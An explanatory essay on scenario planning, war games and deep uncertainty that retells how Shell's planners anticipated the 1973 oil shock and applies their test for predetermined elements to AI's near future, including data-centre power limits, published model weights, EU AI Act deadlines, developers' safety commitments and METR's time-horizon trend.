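# Scenario planning and war games for advanced AI: separating what is fixed from what is uncertain

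## What are scenarios, war games and deep uncertainty?

Scenario planning means preparing a decision by working through several accounts of how the future could unfold. In a war game, people play the actors in a conflict or crisis and respond to one another's moves. Armies, companies and governments have used these methods for decades to think about events that nobody could predict with confidence. Researchers now apply them to artificial intelligence (AI). As Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox noted in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2020), there is no consensus on what AI's long-term impacts will be or when they will arrive.

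Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most or all cognitive work. Some definitions count the share of paid jobs a system could do, while others require expert skill in every field, so a date for AGI means little without knowing which definition it uses. Automated AI R&D means AI systems doing a substantial part of the research that produces better AI. If it works well, each generation could speed up development of the next, though experiments would still need computing power and time.

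In an invented example, a ministry must decide in 2026 whether to license the largest AI models, so that developers would need a permit before releasing one. The example's numbers are also invented.

### Forecasts, and where they stop working

A forecast states what will happen, or how likely it is. The ministry could ask its analysts for the probability p that, within three years, someone uses an unlicensed model to cause a disaster costing 100 billion euros. Suppose that licensing costs the economy 2 billion and would certainly prevent the disaster. Without licensing, the expected loss is p times 100 billion, so licensing is worth its cost whenever p is above 2 per cent. More generally, the rule is to pick the action a with the highest value of Σ pᵢ · u(a, i), where pᵢ is the probability of future i and u(a, i) is how good the result of a would be in that future. Lempert, Popper and Bankes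 (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study from the American research institute RAND, call this approach "predict-then-act". They grant that it is the only logically consistent basis for a decision when its assumptions hold.

The assumptions do hold for parts of the ministry's problem, such as what an inspector costs or how long a permit office takes to process a file, where past records are a fair guide. They are less safe when conditions change. Pierre Wack, who led scenario planning at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell in the 1970s, wrote in *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985) that forecasts are reasonably accurate more often than not, and he thought this made them dangerous. Forecasters usually assume that tomorrow will look much like today, so they miss the major shifts, which is when planners most need forecasts. In the summer of 1981, for example, the median of five prominent forecasts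 for American growth in 1982 was 2.1 per cent, but the economy shrank by 1.8 per cent.

Forecasts over longer periods can miss by even more. In 1964, T. J. Gordon and Olaf Helmer questioned a panel of experts, who made eight specific projections for the year 2000, including regional weather control and mining on the Moon. Lempert and colleagues later found that seven of the eight had failed.

Now suppose that half of the ministry's experts put p at 0.5 per cent and the other half at 10 per cent. The first figure argues against licensing and the second for it, and there is no run of past disasters to settle the matter. Averaging the two gives 5.25 per cent, and so a licence, but that average is nobody's view. The ministry has run into deep uncertainty. Lempert and colleagues apply the term where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of these:

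- how the forces that shape the future act on one another (does a model's size say much about how dangerous it is?);
- what probabilities to give the important variables (is p nearer 0.5 or 10 per cent?);
- how to value the outcomes (how much delay to useful medical research is a given reduction in risk worth?).

They add that when the evidence is compatible with a wide range of probabilities, each side will choose the ones that favour the policy it already wants. A familiar reply from arguments over climate change is that if experts decline to give probabilities, people who know less will supply their own.

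### Scenarios and what goes into them

A scenario is an internally consistent account of how the future could unfold. Planners use it to examine a decision, not as a forecast. Scenarios come in sets, usually of three or four. Lempert and colleagues compare a single scenario to a stool with one leg.

The ministry might write three scenarios. In the first, progress slows and a handful of large developers readily apply for permits. In the second, small, cheap models catch up with the large ones within a year. In the third, automated AI R&D puts one developer far ahead, and it keeps its best system for internal use only. Officials then ask how a licence adopted in 2026 would perform in each. It would work as intended in the first scenario, but in the second it would cover the wrong firms, and in the third it would never apply to the best system, because the developer needs a permit only for release.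 The exercise reveals two assumptions that perhaps nobody had written down: that the most dangerous models will be the largest, and that danger begins at release.

Scenario planning does not help planners judge how likely each story is. Lempert and colleagues also object that, as usually practised, it offers no systematic way to compare strategies, and that any small number of stories is bound to be wrong. Their remedy, robust decision making, uses computers to test strategies against hundreds to millions of cases.

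Scenarios are built from drivers, the forces that shape the future under study. For the ministry, these include the supply of advanced chips, rivalry between states, the cost of training a model and the public mood. Planners sort the drivers before they write anything, starting with what is already fixed.

Wack called such things predetermined elements, meaning events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have not yet unfolded. He gives the example of heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges basin. High water will reach Rishikesh, in the foothills of the Himalayas, within two days, Allahabad three or four days later, and Benares two days after that. This is predictable because the rain has already fallen. In the ministry's case, a developer may already have published the weights of a powerful model, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Copies would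 then be on computers around the world, and a later licensing requirement could not recall them, whatever else happens.

Wack warned that errors in studies of the future usually come from poor observation rather than poor reasoning. For example, an official who wrongly believes that every powerful model is stored only on its developer's servers could reason correctly and still design a useless licence.

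A critical uncertainty is a driver that could go more than one way and would change the decision. Whether small models catch up with large ones is critical for the ministry, because if they do, the case for licensing by size fails. Wack insisted that planners explain these uncertainties as clearly as the predetermined elements, since decision makers have a right to know how uncertain the drivers are.

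Once the drivers are sorted, the ministry needs a way to tell which scenario is unfolding. A signpost is an observable event or measurement, chosen in advance, that shows which future is arriving or that an assumption has failed. For example, the ministry could commit to reconsidering the size threshold if any model below it matches the licensed models on an agreed test of hacking skill. Choosing the test beforehand matters because officials who have spent a year defending the threshold will be tempted to dismiss an awkward result as an exception. An article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East compares this kind of monitoring to a pilot's use of radar and of radio signals from the planes ahead. Signposts are a little more limited than radar, because they cover only the futures that somebody thought of.

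### "Critical" and "deep" are different properties

"Critical" describes how a driver bears on a decision, while "deep" describes what people know about it, so a driver can have either property without the other.

Suppose the ministry's country holds an election next spring and the opposition has promised to repeal any licence. The result is critical because, if repeal is likely, the ministry may prefer a voluntary scheme that would survive a change of government. But the uncertainty need not be deep. Polls and decades of past results may lead analysts who agree on little else to agree that the opposition has about a one-in-three chance of winning. The ministry can then use that probability to calculate the expected value of each option.

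By contrast, AI's effect on wages by 2050 is deeply uncertain in all three respects, because economists disagree about the mechanism and the odds, and citizens disagree about which outcomes would be good. But the ministry can leave this question out if the licence exists only to keep dangerous models from being released over the next few years, since no answer would change the licence. A labour ministry planning its schools would need to consider the question, even though the uncertainty is the same, because the answer could change its plans.

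Automated AI R&D has both properties for the licensing decision. Experts have no agreed model of how much it would speed up progress, and if the speed-up were large, a licence triggered by release would come too late.

Common practice captures only part of this distinction. In one widely used procedure, which Lempert and colleagues take from the scenario planner Peter Schwartz, a group ranks the driving forces by how important they are to the decision and how uncertain they are. This separates importance from uncertainty, but it does not distinguish uncertainty with agreed probabilities from uncertainty without them. The result of a coin toss, for example, is uncertain even though everyone agrees on the probability.

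### Tabletop exercises and war games

In a written scenario, the author decides how everyone behaves. The ministry's officials may misjudge how the developers would act, or how they themselves would. Exercises with live participants are meant to correct for this.

A tabletop exercise is a facilitated discussion in which participants, often in assigned roles, respond to an unfolding fictional situation. The ministry would put its lawyers, its press office, the police and someone from a developer around a table. The facilitator announces that thieves have copied a licensed model and, an hour later, that the copy is running on servers abroad. Participants say what they would do, whom they would call and under what legal power. This works well for finding gaps in a plan, such as nobody having the authority to suspend a permit at a weekend. A simple exercise reveals little about how developers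 would adapt to licensing over several years, because the second announcement comes no matter how participants respond to the first.

In a war game, the players' decisions change the course of events, and other players respond to them. One team plays the ministry and announces the licence. The team playing a developer moves its release to another country, where the team playing the government offers a permit within a week. The ministry's team then has to decide whether to block the model at home, negotiate or give way.

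Avin and colleagues list conditions under which this sort of role-play is worth the effort. Outcomes should depend on the interacting decisions of several parties, their options should be ambiguous or poorly known, and many complex organisations may have to work together. Research on forecasting adds that large changes should lie ahead and that the decision-makers should be in conflict. Licensing the largest models meets all these conditions fairly well, but setting the permit fee does not and would be better done with a spreadsheet.

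A facilitator, a written rule or a computer model determines what follows from each move, for instance whether the developer's engineers agree to work under the foreign permit. This is called adjudication. In the unstructured AI games that Avin and colleagues ran, results depended heavily on how the facilitator thought the world works. A war game can therefore reveal a countermove the ministry had missed, but each play follows only one path, and different players or a different facilitator might have taken another. The game can't establish how likely the countermove is.

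Organisations differ on what separates a war game from a scenario exercise. Military writers often reserve the term "war game" for simulated armed conflict between at least two sides, while companies run "business war games" that involve no fighting.

### Where the methods came from

War games are the oldest of these methods. Around the turn of the nineteenth century, German designers adapted chess to represent infantry, cavalry and artillery, but the pieces still moved from square to square. Georg Leopold von Reisswitz, a Prussian nobleman, removed the grid and presented his version to the king in 1812. His son, a junior officer, then introduced an umpire. Players wrote orders, and the umpire moved the troops as he thought real soldiers would have interpreted those orders. He also rolled dice to determine losses and hid from each side what it could not see. When the younger Reisswitz presented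 this *Kriegsspiel* ("war game") in 1824, the chief of the Prussian general staff called it a school for war, and the army soon made it compulsory in officer training (Heinemann, 2024).

Adjudication was a problem in early war games. According to the Naval Postgraduate School's *Distant History (including First Generation war games)*, play became steadily more competitive, the procedures grew to cover small details of movement, and many players exploited the rules to win instead of studying military problems. In 1876 General Julius von Verdy du Vernois proposed dropping the rules and letting the umpire decide every outcome. Officers found this "free" Kriegsspiel easier to learn, but its results depended on one man's opinion. Designers of AI games still have to choose between rules that players can exploit and an umpire's subjective judgment.

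Scenarios originated in the Cold War. In the 1950s Herman Kahn, who worked on military questions at RAND, wrote descriptions of the future as though people living in it had written them. He reportedly took the name "scenario" when the nearby Hollywood studios switched to "screenplay", according to Lempert and colleagues. In France, Gaston Berger was developing a similar method to guide public policy.

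Wack and his colleagues at Shell's French company knew Kahn's approach and wondered whether a business could use it. Shell began experimenting with scenarios in 1971, kept its old forecasting system running as a precaution, and by 1973 was recommending scenarios to the whole group. Wack and Edward Newland shaped the practice at Shell, largely by separating what was already determined about oil from what was still uncertain. According to Harvard Business Review (2013), Shell-style scenario planning has never really been about prediction.

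Decision-making under deep uncertainty is the youngest of the three traditions. Its founders shared the scenario planners' distrust of single forecasts but wanted a firmer way to choose between policies. By the early 2000s, computers were fast enough to test a policy against very many possible futures. The field has held regular meetings since 2013, and its practitioners work mostly on water supply, transport, energy and climate. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that advice based on predictions can undermine trust when both experts and decision makers are sure to be surprised. He proposes that experts use several models and work with the people affected to develop robust strategies, which perform acceptably well across many futures.

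## How did Shell separate what was already determined from what was uncertain?

The oil market around 1970 looked much less predictable than a flood moving down the Ganges. Demand was growing fast, the governments of the producing countries were becoming more assertive, and nobody knew what a barrel would cost in ten years. Wack describes how Shell's planners looked for developments that were already determined, as a flood is once the rain has fallen upstream, and how they twice produced scenarios that managers could not use.

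Shell's planning system looked only six years ahead, so the company asked a dozen of its largest businesses to try looking 15 years ahead. They concluded that the oil market, long oversupplied, would soon favour sellers, with almost no spare production capacity. The countries around the Persian Gulf would have to supply whatever the rest of the world could not, and they would probably refuse to raise production as steeply as that required. Shell had no way to tell how much of this was bound to happen.

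### The French two-by-two

Shell's French company, where Wack then worked, tried scenarios first. It based them on two obvious uncertainties about France. Natural gas, the only fuel that could compete with oil, might turn out to be plentiful or scarce. The French state, whose rules favoured national companies and held down Shell's market share, might liberalise the market to comply with European policy or keep its existing rules. Combining these possibilities gave four scenarios.

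Describing all four combinations in the usual detail would have almost quadrupled the planners' work. The more serious problem was that the grid didn't help managers decide what to do. Each box had an obvious strategy, but the strategies contradicted one another. For example, Shell should expand in France if gas was scarce and the market was open, but hold back if gas was plentiful and the market was closed. Managers already knew that gas might be scarce and that the law might change, and combining the two questions didn't help them answer either one.

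Such grids were never central to Shell's practice, according to *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013), a history based on interviews with almost every surviving veteran of the scenario team. Peter Schwartz, who ran the team in the early 1980s, later promoted the grids as a consultant. Many people now think of them as the Shell method.

In 1971 the planners in London ran into the same difficulty on a larger scale. One of their four scenarios carried over the existing forecast. Another assumed that producing governments would triple the money they collected on each barrel when the Tehran price agreement came up for renegotiation in 1975. In the third, the world economy grew at half the expected rate, and in the fourth, coal and nuclear energy took part of oil's market. The scenarios were internally consistent and covered a wide range of futures, but top management could not use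 them.

Wack attributed this to the scenarios' lack of structure for judging uncertainty, not to a fear of uncertainty itself. The same managers regularly decided whether to risk $5 million or $50 million on exploration that might find nothing. But for those decisions they had geological theory, survey data and comparisons with similar rock formations, and they knew ways to spread the risk.

The exercise did have one useful by-product. As the planners worked out how the uncertainties affected one another, they found that some outcomes that had seemed possible were not.

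### What each producer wanted

The planners now took the oil-producing countries one at a time and asked what each government would do if it followed its own interest.

Shell's planners plotted Iran's reserves and production under each of the 1971 scenarios. The industry would find more Iranian oil than it pumped for about five years, then pump more than it found for the next five. In every scenario, the number of years the reserves would last fell quickly. Iran would therefore stop trying to sell more oil and try to sell it at a higher price, perhaps cutting production. This conclusion was valuable because it held whichever scenario came true. Wack stressed that Iran's reasons had nothing to do with hostility to the West, and that he would have done the same in its position.

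Saudi Arabia had a different reason to limit production. The oil companies planned for it to produce 20 million barrels a day by 1985. Unless the world economy grew very slowly, the government would earn more from that than it could usefully spend, and inflation and devaluation would reduce the value of the surplus it kept in banks. Oil left in the ground was a better investment, as the Saudi oil minister, Sheikh Yamani, said.

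Wack then sorted the main oil exporters by the size of their reserves and by their absorptive capacity, meaning their ability to spend oil income productively. A country with plenty of both could have raised production for years and would have wanted to, but according to Wack, no such country existed. Indonesia had a large population and an enormous need for money, but it did not have reserves as large as Saudi Arabia's. If it had, he thought, supply might have kept up with the growth in demand that the oil companies expected.

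The French grid crossed two open questions, which multiplied the possibilities. This grid also crosses two variables, but both were facts about countries at the time, so crossing them ruled out a possibility.

The planners did the same for the consuming countries. American oil production had already peaked, and natural gas production levelled off in 1972. Coal companies were not developing new supplies because forecasters expected nuclear power to replace coal, but nuclear plants were not coming into operation fast enough. The United States therefore had to meet even a 3 or 4 per cent increase in energy demand largely with imported oil. Japan's economy was growing by 11 or 12 per cent a year and its demand for oil by about 20 per cent. So demand was rising fastest for the oil that its owners had least reason to produce.

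### The 1972 scenarios and the three miracles

In September 1972 Wack presented six new scenarios to Shell's top managers. According to Shell's book marking 40 years of its scenarios, he gave a three-hour performance in which he drew the future as a river that forked into two streams, each of which divided into three.

The three scenarios in the A family all began with a disruption of the oil supply, which the planners timed for the 1975 renegotiation of the Tehran agreement. In A1 private companies dealt with the shortage, in A2 governments took charge, and in A3 neither solved the problem and an energy crisis followed.

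All this was far from what Shell's managers believed. Wack summed up their outlook as "explore and drill, build refineries, order tankers, and expand markets". He expected them to ignore a view so unlike their own. His team therefore built the B family of scenarios on the managers' assumption that there would somehow be enough energy, and worked out what else would have to be true for that to happen.

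In B1, demand stayed within supply because the world economy grew slowly for about ten years. The planners found this hard to believe, since a boom was already beginning and no government would accept the resulting unemployment. In B2, everyone acted with great foresight. Producers and consumers traded concessions, and consumers immediately cut their use of oil. Wack admitted that his team could not justify B2 rationally, but they kept it because the worst does not always happen.

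B3 assumed a very large supply of oil, and the planners called it the "three miracles" scenario because it required three very unlikely things to happen at once.

The first was a miracle of exploration. To meet the demand forecast for 1985, Saudi Arabia would have to produce 24 million barrels a day, Africa 13 million, and Alaska and Canada 6 million. Shell's exploration staff put the chance of finding the necessary reserves at 30 per cent in any one oil province, but very low in all of them together. As an illustration (the calculation is not Wack's), the chance for three independent provinces would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 per cent. If the provinces were not independent, perhaps because a better drilling technique raised the odds everywhere, the chance could be higher, but it could not exceed 30 per cent.

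The scenario also needed a political miracle, in which producing countries willingly used up their one valuable resource to suit their customers and banked the money even though it would lose value. Finally, because production would be running at full capacity, there could be no war in the region, no natural disaster and no unexpected peak in demand.

The argument worked because the planners accepted the managers' plans and listed what those plans required, rather than telling managers that the plans would fail. In response, top management adopted scenario planning in the central offices and the larger operating companies, and decided to warn the governments of the main oil-consuming countries.

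### The phantom scenarios of 1973

Wack writes that by 1973 the planners regarded the disruption as predetermined. They discarded each scenario in the B family for a different reason. The industrial economies had recovered from the 1971 recession, which ruled out the slow-growth scenario. Another required three miracles, which were as unlikely as before. B2 depended on governments acting early, but the planners talked to governments and concluded that governments would react only once the crisis had come.

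Shell's planners remained uncertain about when the disruption would come, how high the price would go, and how governments and companies would respond. Because they did not know the timing, they simulated the shock before, during and after a recession. The results led Shell to prepare for a much deeper economic decline than it might otherwise have expected. The planners expected West Germany to rely mostly on the market and France to intervene more.

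Shell's managers were enjoying the strongest boom in two decades and did not want to stop building refineries and tankers. The planners wrote two "phantom" scenarios for them, which the planners themselves considered illusions. In one, business continued as usual for five more years before the disruption, and in the other for 15. The planners chose these periods because an oil installation typically needed about five years to come into service and about 15 to pay for itself.

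Shell's planners used the phantom scenarios to measure regret, roughly what Shell would lose by preparing for a disruption that came late. Suppose Shell cancelled a refinery. If the disruption came five years late, the refinery would have opened just as demand weakened, and Shell would have little to regret. If it came 15 years late, the refinery would have paid for itself, and Shell would have given up years of sales. A manager could weigh that loss against the cost of owning an idle refinery if the disruption came when the planners expected, without having to agree with them about how likely a crisis was.

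According to Wack, only two developments could have delayed the disruption, and the planners ruled out both. Explorers might have found reserves as large as the Middle East's in a region that could easily spend the income, or the consuming countries might have taken political or military control of the producers.

### A test for predetermined elements

Wack defined predetermined elements but gave no test for them. The four conditions below are reconstructed from what his team did, and the entries on dams in the flood column are additions to his example.

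| Condition | Flood at Benares | Oil disruption, as the planners saw it in 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| The cause has already occurred. | Heavy rain has fallen on the upper basin. | Consumers depend on imported oil, spare capacity is almost gone, and no country has both ample reserves and ample use for the money. |
| Planners understand the path from cause to consequence. | The water takes a known number of days to reach each city. | Producers gain by holding oil back, so supply tightens and the price rises. |
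| They can name the developments that could stop it. | A dam or a diversion upstream. | A second Middle East in a region able to spend the income, or seizure of the producers. |
| They can rule those developments out within the period. | Nobody can build a dam in a week. | The planners judged that neither would happen in time. |

What counts as already determined depends on the period being studied. The planners believed, for example, that even a wartime crash programme could not deliver alternative fuels before the 1980s. That made these fuels irrelevant to a crisis in the 1970s, but it would not have justified ignoring them in a study of the 1990s.

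The third condition depends on the planners' imagination, because they cannot rule out a development they have not thought of. The fourth can rest on an unacknowledged guess. Geologists could say something about the chance of a second Middle East, and engineers knew how long a new field takes to develop. But whether Western governments would seize oilfields was a political judgement, and Wack reports his team's answer without giving their reasons.

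The test also separates whether an event will happen from when it will happen. The planners had a strong case for a disruption, but they took the date, 1975, from the schedule of a price agreement. They also did not know what would trigger the crisis. Wack compared accidents in the oil business to typhoons in the Philippines, where people build strong roofs without knowing when the next storm will come.

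### What the planners missed

In October 1973 war broke out between Israel and its neighbours, and Arab producers imposed an embargo on countries that supported Israel. This was two years earlier than the planners had expected, as Turnbull (2022) notes in *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’*, a study of Wack's papers and British government archives. The price of crude oil rose from about $2.50 a barrel to $11 within weeks, according to Shell.

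Shell's scenarios correctly anticipated that the oil price would rise, but not by how much. Jefferson (2022), who became Shell's chief economist a year after its January 1973 scenario book appeared, gives $6.15 as the highest price in that book in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*. The business writer Art Kleiner gives a higher figure in *The man who saw the future* (strategy+business, 2003), where he has the planners warning of as much as $10. Jefferson's figure deserves more weight because he takes it from the scenario book.

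It is also unclear how certain the planners were before the embargo. "We knew it would happen," Wack wrote in 1985, but the planners were more cautious in the documents that Jefferson quotes. In the January 1973 book, they expected sudden changes in price and supply at some point before 1980, but only in the A scenarios. In May they issued a report on a single threatening scenario and conceded that it rested on "an extreme assumption". Sources also disagree about the date of Shell's most famous image, "the Rapids", a stretch of white water through which the company would have to steer. Wack places it in 1973, but Jefferson says it was introduced in a planning book of October 1974, a year after the embargo began. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (Cornelius, Van de Putte and Romani, 2005) also dates it to 1974.

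Jefferson's memory also has lapses. He describes the scenario team of 1974 as mindful of *Our Common Future*, a United Nations report that came out in 1987. But he supports his dates for Shell's planning books with titles and page numbers. There is good evidence that the planners gave a serious warning before October 1973, but the claim that they had already moved the disruption from "likely" to "certain" rests largely on Wack's account 12 years later. A predetermined element is much easier to recognise after it has arrived.

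The warning also influenced fewer managers than is commonly believed. The 1972 presentations were well received, and the planners thought they had won over a large share of Shell's second tier of managers. Over the following months, Wack found that no more than a third of the company's critical decision centres were acting on the scenarios. He concluded that managers decide according to a mental picture of how the world works, and that a report has little effect unless it changes that picture. He therefore designed the 1973 scenarios around the managers' own concerns. Even then, he says, some managers had doubts until the events of October convinced them.

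### Did the scenarios make Shell richer?

Shell credits the 1973 scenarios with gains "running into the billions of dollars" from selling refineries and other installations or choosing not to replace them. strategy+business gives a similar account. *Forbes* had called Shell the "Ugly Sister" of the oil industry for its weak finances in the late 1960s, but the company later became one of the industry's two leaders, with Exxon. Cornelius and colleagues, two of whom worked for Shell, also write that scenarios gave Shell a competitive advantage.

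These accounts don't show what Shell would have done without scenarios. Shell was already more decentralised than its main rivals, and Wack himself says this helped it adjust faster once the crisis came. He also credits the scenarios with encouraging Shell to decentralise further, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

Other oil companies also saw trouble ahead. Andersson (2021), in *Ghost in a Shell*, notes that BP predicted in a study that OPEC, the producers' cartel, would restrict supply. Turnbull adds that other oil companies warned governments of coming shortages. If several companies expected a crisis and only some prospered, foresight can't be the whole explanation, and how they responded must matter too.

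Fosbrook (2017), in *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies*, argues that scenarios gained their standing through the growing business of "thought leadership", in which companies came to rely on the presenters' charisma. Fosbrook doubts that Wack's scenarios affected Shell's operations. Turnbull welcomes the scepticism but finds evidence in Wack's papers that the scenarios did influence the company. Andersson treats them as tools for influencing governments and the public as well as Shell's managers. Turnbull's account of the May 1973 report supports this view. In the report, Shell urged consuming countries to save energy, hoping that lower demand would weaken the threat of nationalisation. When a company tells a government that a crisis is inevitable, such interests are a reason to check its reasoning, though they do not make its analysis wrong.

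In Jefferson's experience, the scenario team influenced investment mainly by discouraging projects based on unfounded optimism. In 1975, for instance, Shell's chemicals business was considering a major expansion because orders were recovering. Jefferson persuaded its planners that customers were only rebuilding their stocks. Such advice may have saved Shell a great deal of money, though the losses it avoided are hard to estimate.

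Shell's later record is mixed, and accounts of it differ. Jefferson says he had a hunch in 1976 that opponents would overthrow the Shah of Iran, and that only one colleague on the team took it seriously. The Shah fell in 1979 and oil prices soared again. Jefferson also accuses Wack and his colleague Edward Newland of preparing too late for the price collapse of the mid-1980s, whereas Cornelius and colleagues report that the 1982 and 1984 scenarios included a sharp fall in price. Both may be right, since including a price fall in a scenario does not mean that anyone prepared for it. According to Wilkinson and Kupers, Shell's top managers largely ignored the scenarios in the 1980s, and the company has nearly ended the practice at least three times.

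strategy+business makes the most damaging charge, that Shell often ignored its own scenarios and that heeding them might have spared it some extremely costly failed investments in the 1970s and 1980s. The article does not name these investments. The failure for which there is most detail does not fit the charge. In 1973 Shell bought half of Gulf General Atomics, which had a new type of nuclear reactor. It later concluded that it could not build the reactor profitably at realistic prices, and Gulf bought out its share in 1981. Jefferson traces the purchase to the scenario work itself. The planners had expected dearer oil to bring more coal and nuclear power into use, and Jimmy Davidson, then head of planning, later recalled that the work of Newland and his colleagues "resulted directly" in Shell's investments in both.

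Judged by the four conditions, the planners had good grounds for expecting higher oil prices, but much weaker grounds for expecting those prices to make reactors profitable. Some people had already pointed out in 1971 that nuclear plants took a long time to build, raised safety concerns and were hard to fit into the electricity grid. Any of these problems could have kept reactors unprofitable even if oil prices rose, and the planners had not ruled them out. Shell dropped rapid nuclear expansion from its scenarios in 1978 because of the long lead times.

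## Which parts of AI's near future are fixed, and which are uncertain?

The mistake Shell's planners made about nuclear reactors is easy to repeat with AI. To avoid it, a planner at the end of November 2026 can use the four conditions drawn from Wack's work to check that a development's cause has already occurred and that nothing is likely to stop its consequence. Five features of AI's near future often look fixed: data centres under construction, published model weights, dates written into law, developers' public commitments and the rising trend in what models can do. Only the published weights meet all four conditions over the next two years.

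### Data centres and their electricity

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77 per cent more than in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). Much of this money buys data centres and their chips. Where the chips are already running, the effect is fixed, since the owner can train larger models or serve more users.

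A half-built data centre still needs electricity, and a political decision in Texas has made that harder to get. On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre seeking a connection to the main Texas grid. The same day, ERCOT, which operates the grid, stopped giving data centres of 75 megawatts or more approval to switch on, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. ERCOT also suspended its first group study of large power users. In September Abbott halted new environmental permits for data centres until the audit was complete, according to DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*.

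The state began issuing permits again on 16 November, but these permits allow construction, not connection to the grid. As of 28 November, there was no public sign that ERCOT had lifted its own pause, although a widely shared story claimed that the freeze was over. ERCOT is due to file two reports by 10 December, and the state's utility commissioners plan to discuss them a week later.

The audit also shows why a queue of projects is poor evidence of what will be built. Developers had asked ERCOT to connect more than 474 gigawatts, about 90 per cent of it for data centres (Casper, 2026, *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*). Record demand on the Texas grid is 91 gigawatts. In September, ERCOT provisionally placed 204 projects totalling 66.4 gigawatts in its top tier and 158 totalling 127.9 gigawatts in its second. It excluded 373 more, totalling 302.2 gigawatts,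 from the group study. Officials said the pause could also affect ERCOT's long-term demand forecast (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*), so a planner cannot simply use that forecast instead.

Developers have some ways around the pause. It may not apply to sites that generate all their own power, or to about 50 Texas counties outside ERCOT's region, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). Developers can also build in other states, though DCD reported in September that Loudoun County in Virginia, a major centre of the industry, had voted to pause new applications. The world will therefore almost certainly have more computing power by 2028, but it is uncertain when any particular site will open. A strategy that needs one Texas cluster running by next summer depends on what officials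 decide this winter.

### Published weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, no law can recall them, so planners can treat the model's capabilities as permanently available to anyone with suitable hardware.

Those capabilities are already considerable. SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026) reports that the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi says its open model MiMo-V2.6-Pro scores 46.3 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the leading closed model in late September, scored 58.

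How much damage people will do with the published models is less certain, because it also depends on how well their targets defend themselves. It is also uncertain whether developers will publish stronger models. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, treats this as one of nine core uncertainties in its scenario set *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, asking whether the public will have the weights of a model trained with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations.

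### Dates in law

A date set in law can still change, as happened with the European Union's AI Act. The Act was in force in 2025, and most of its duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. The legal briefing *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reported that the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline. The amendment moved these duties to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI built into regulated products, which already had a later deadline, moved to 2 August 2028.

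The date failed the test because nobody could rule out a delay. Legislators can change a legal duty both before and after it takes effect. Planners who had asked what companies would need in order to comply would have noticed that the standards were missing, and the Commission's proposal then gave them eight months' warning.

Some legal dates are more likely to hold than others. New York's RAISE Act, which regulates developers of the most advanced models, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators have little time left to move that date, though a court could still suspend the law. The new European dates are further away, and legislators there have already shown they will move them if industry is not ready.

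### Developers' commitments

Changing the AI Act required agreement between the European Parliament and the member states' governments. A company can change its own policy alone.

Anthropic, which develops Claude, had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped this pledge in the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

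Shell's planners had asked what each oil producer would do if it followed its own interest. Asking the same about Anthropic would have exposed the weakness in its pledge to pause. A company that pauses alone may lose ground to its rivals, so keeping the pledge would have harmed Anthropic most in a close race, when the company would also have been under the most pressure to abandon it.

Anthropic has since revised the policy again. The version in effect since July includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic's models meet it when their overall capabilities improve, or the company expects them to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from,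 say, more computing power. In the filing for its share sale, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reads her colleagues' report on Anthropic as evidence that the company has already crossed it. People can therefore disagree about when a commitment applies even if the commitment itself doesn't change.

### Why a steady trend is not predetermined

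METR also produces the best-known measure of AI progress, the time horizon. METR gives models tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a human expert. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length, in human expert time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, this measures difficulty, not how long a model can work unattended. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about four minutes. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026, reached at least 16 hours.

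The horizon has kept doubling, but the doubling time depends on the starting year. In January METR (2026) put it at about 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that the figure since 2023 became 129 days after METR corrected an error in March. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have also given figures of about four months. The institute's figure is for tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time.

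If the horizon is H₀ today and doubles every d days, it will be H₀ × 2^(t/d) after t days. Starting from 16 hours, and counting 40 hours as a working week, the different doubling times give very different results:

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 3.6 times | about 210 hours, or 5 working weeks |
| 4 months | 8 times | about 1,000 hours, or 6 months of work |
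| 89 days | 17 times | about 4,700 hours, or more than 2 years of work |

So anyone who calls the trend fixed has to say which trend. The larger problem is that most of the causes of future progress have not happened yet. Each further doubling of the time horizon needs chips and the money to buy them, electricity, new research ideas and a developer willing to train the next model.

Companies hold unreleased models that are more capable than their public ones, as the forecaster Peter Wildeford points out in a comment quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Some of what the public will see in 2027 therefore already exists, although the companies can still decide not to release it.

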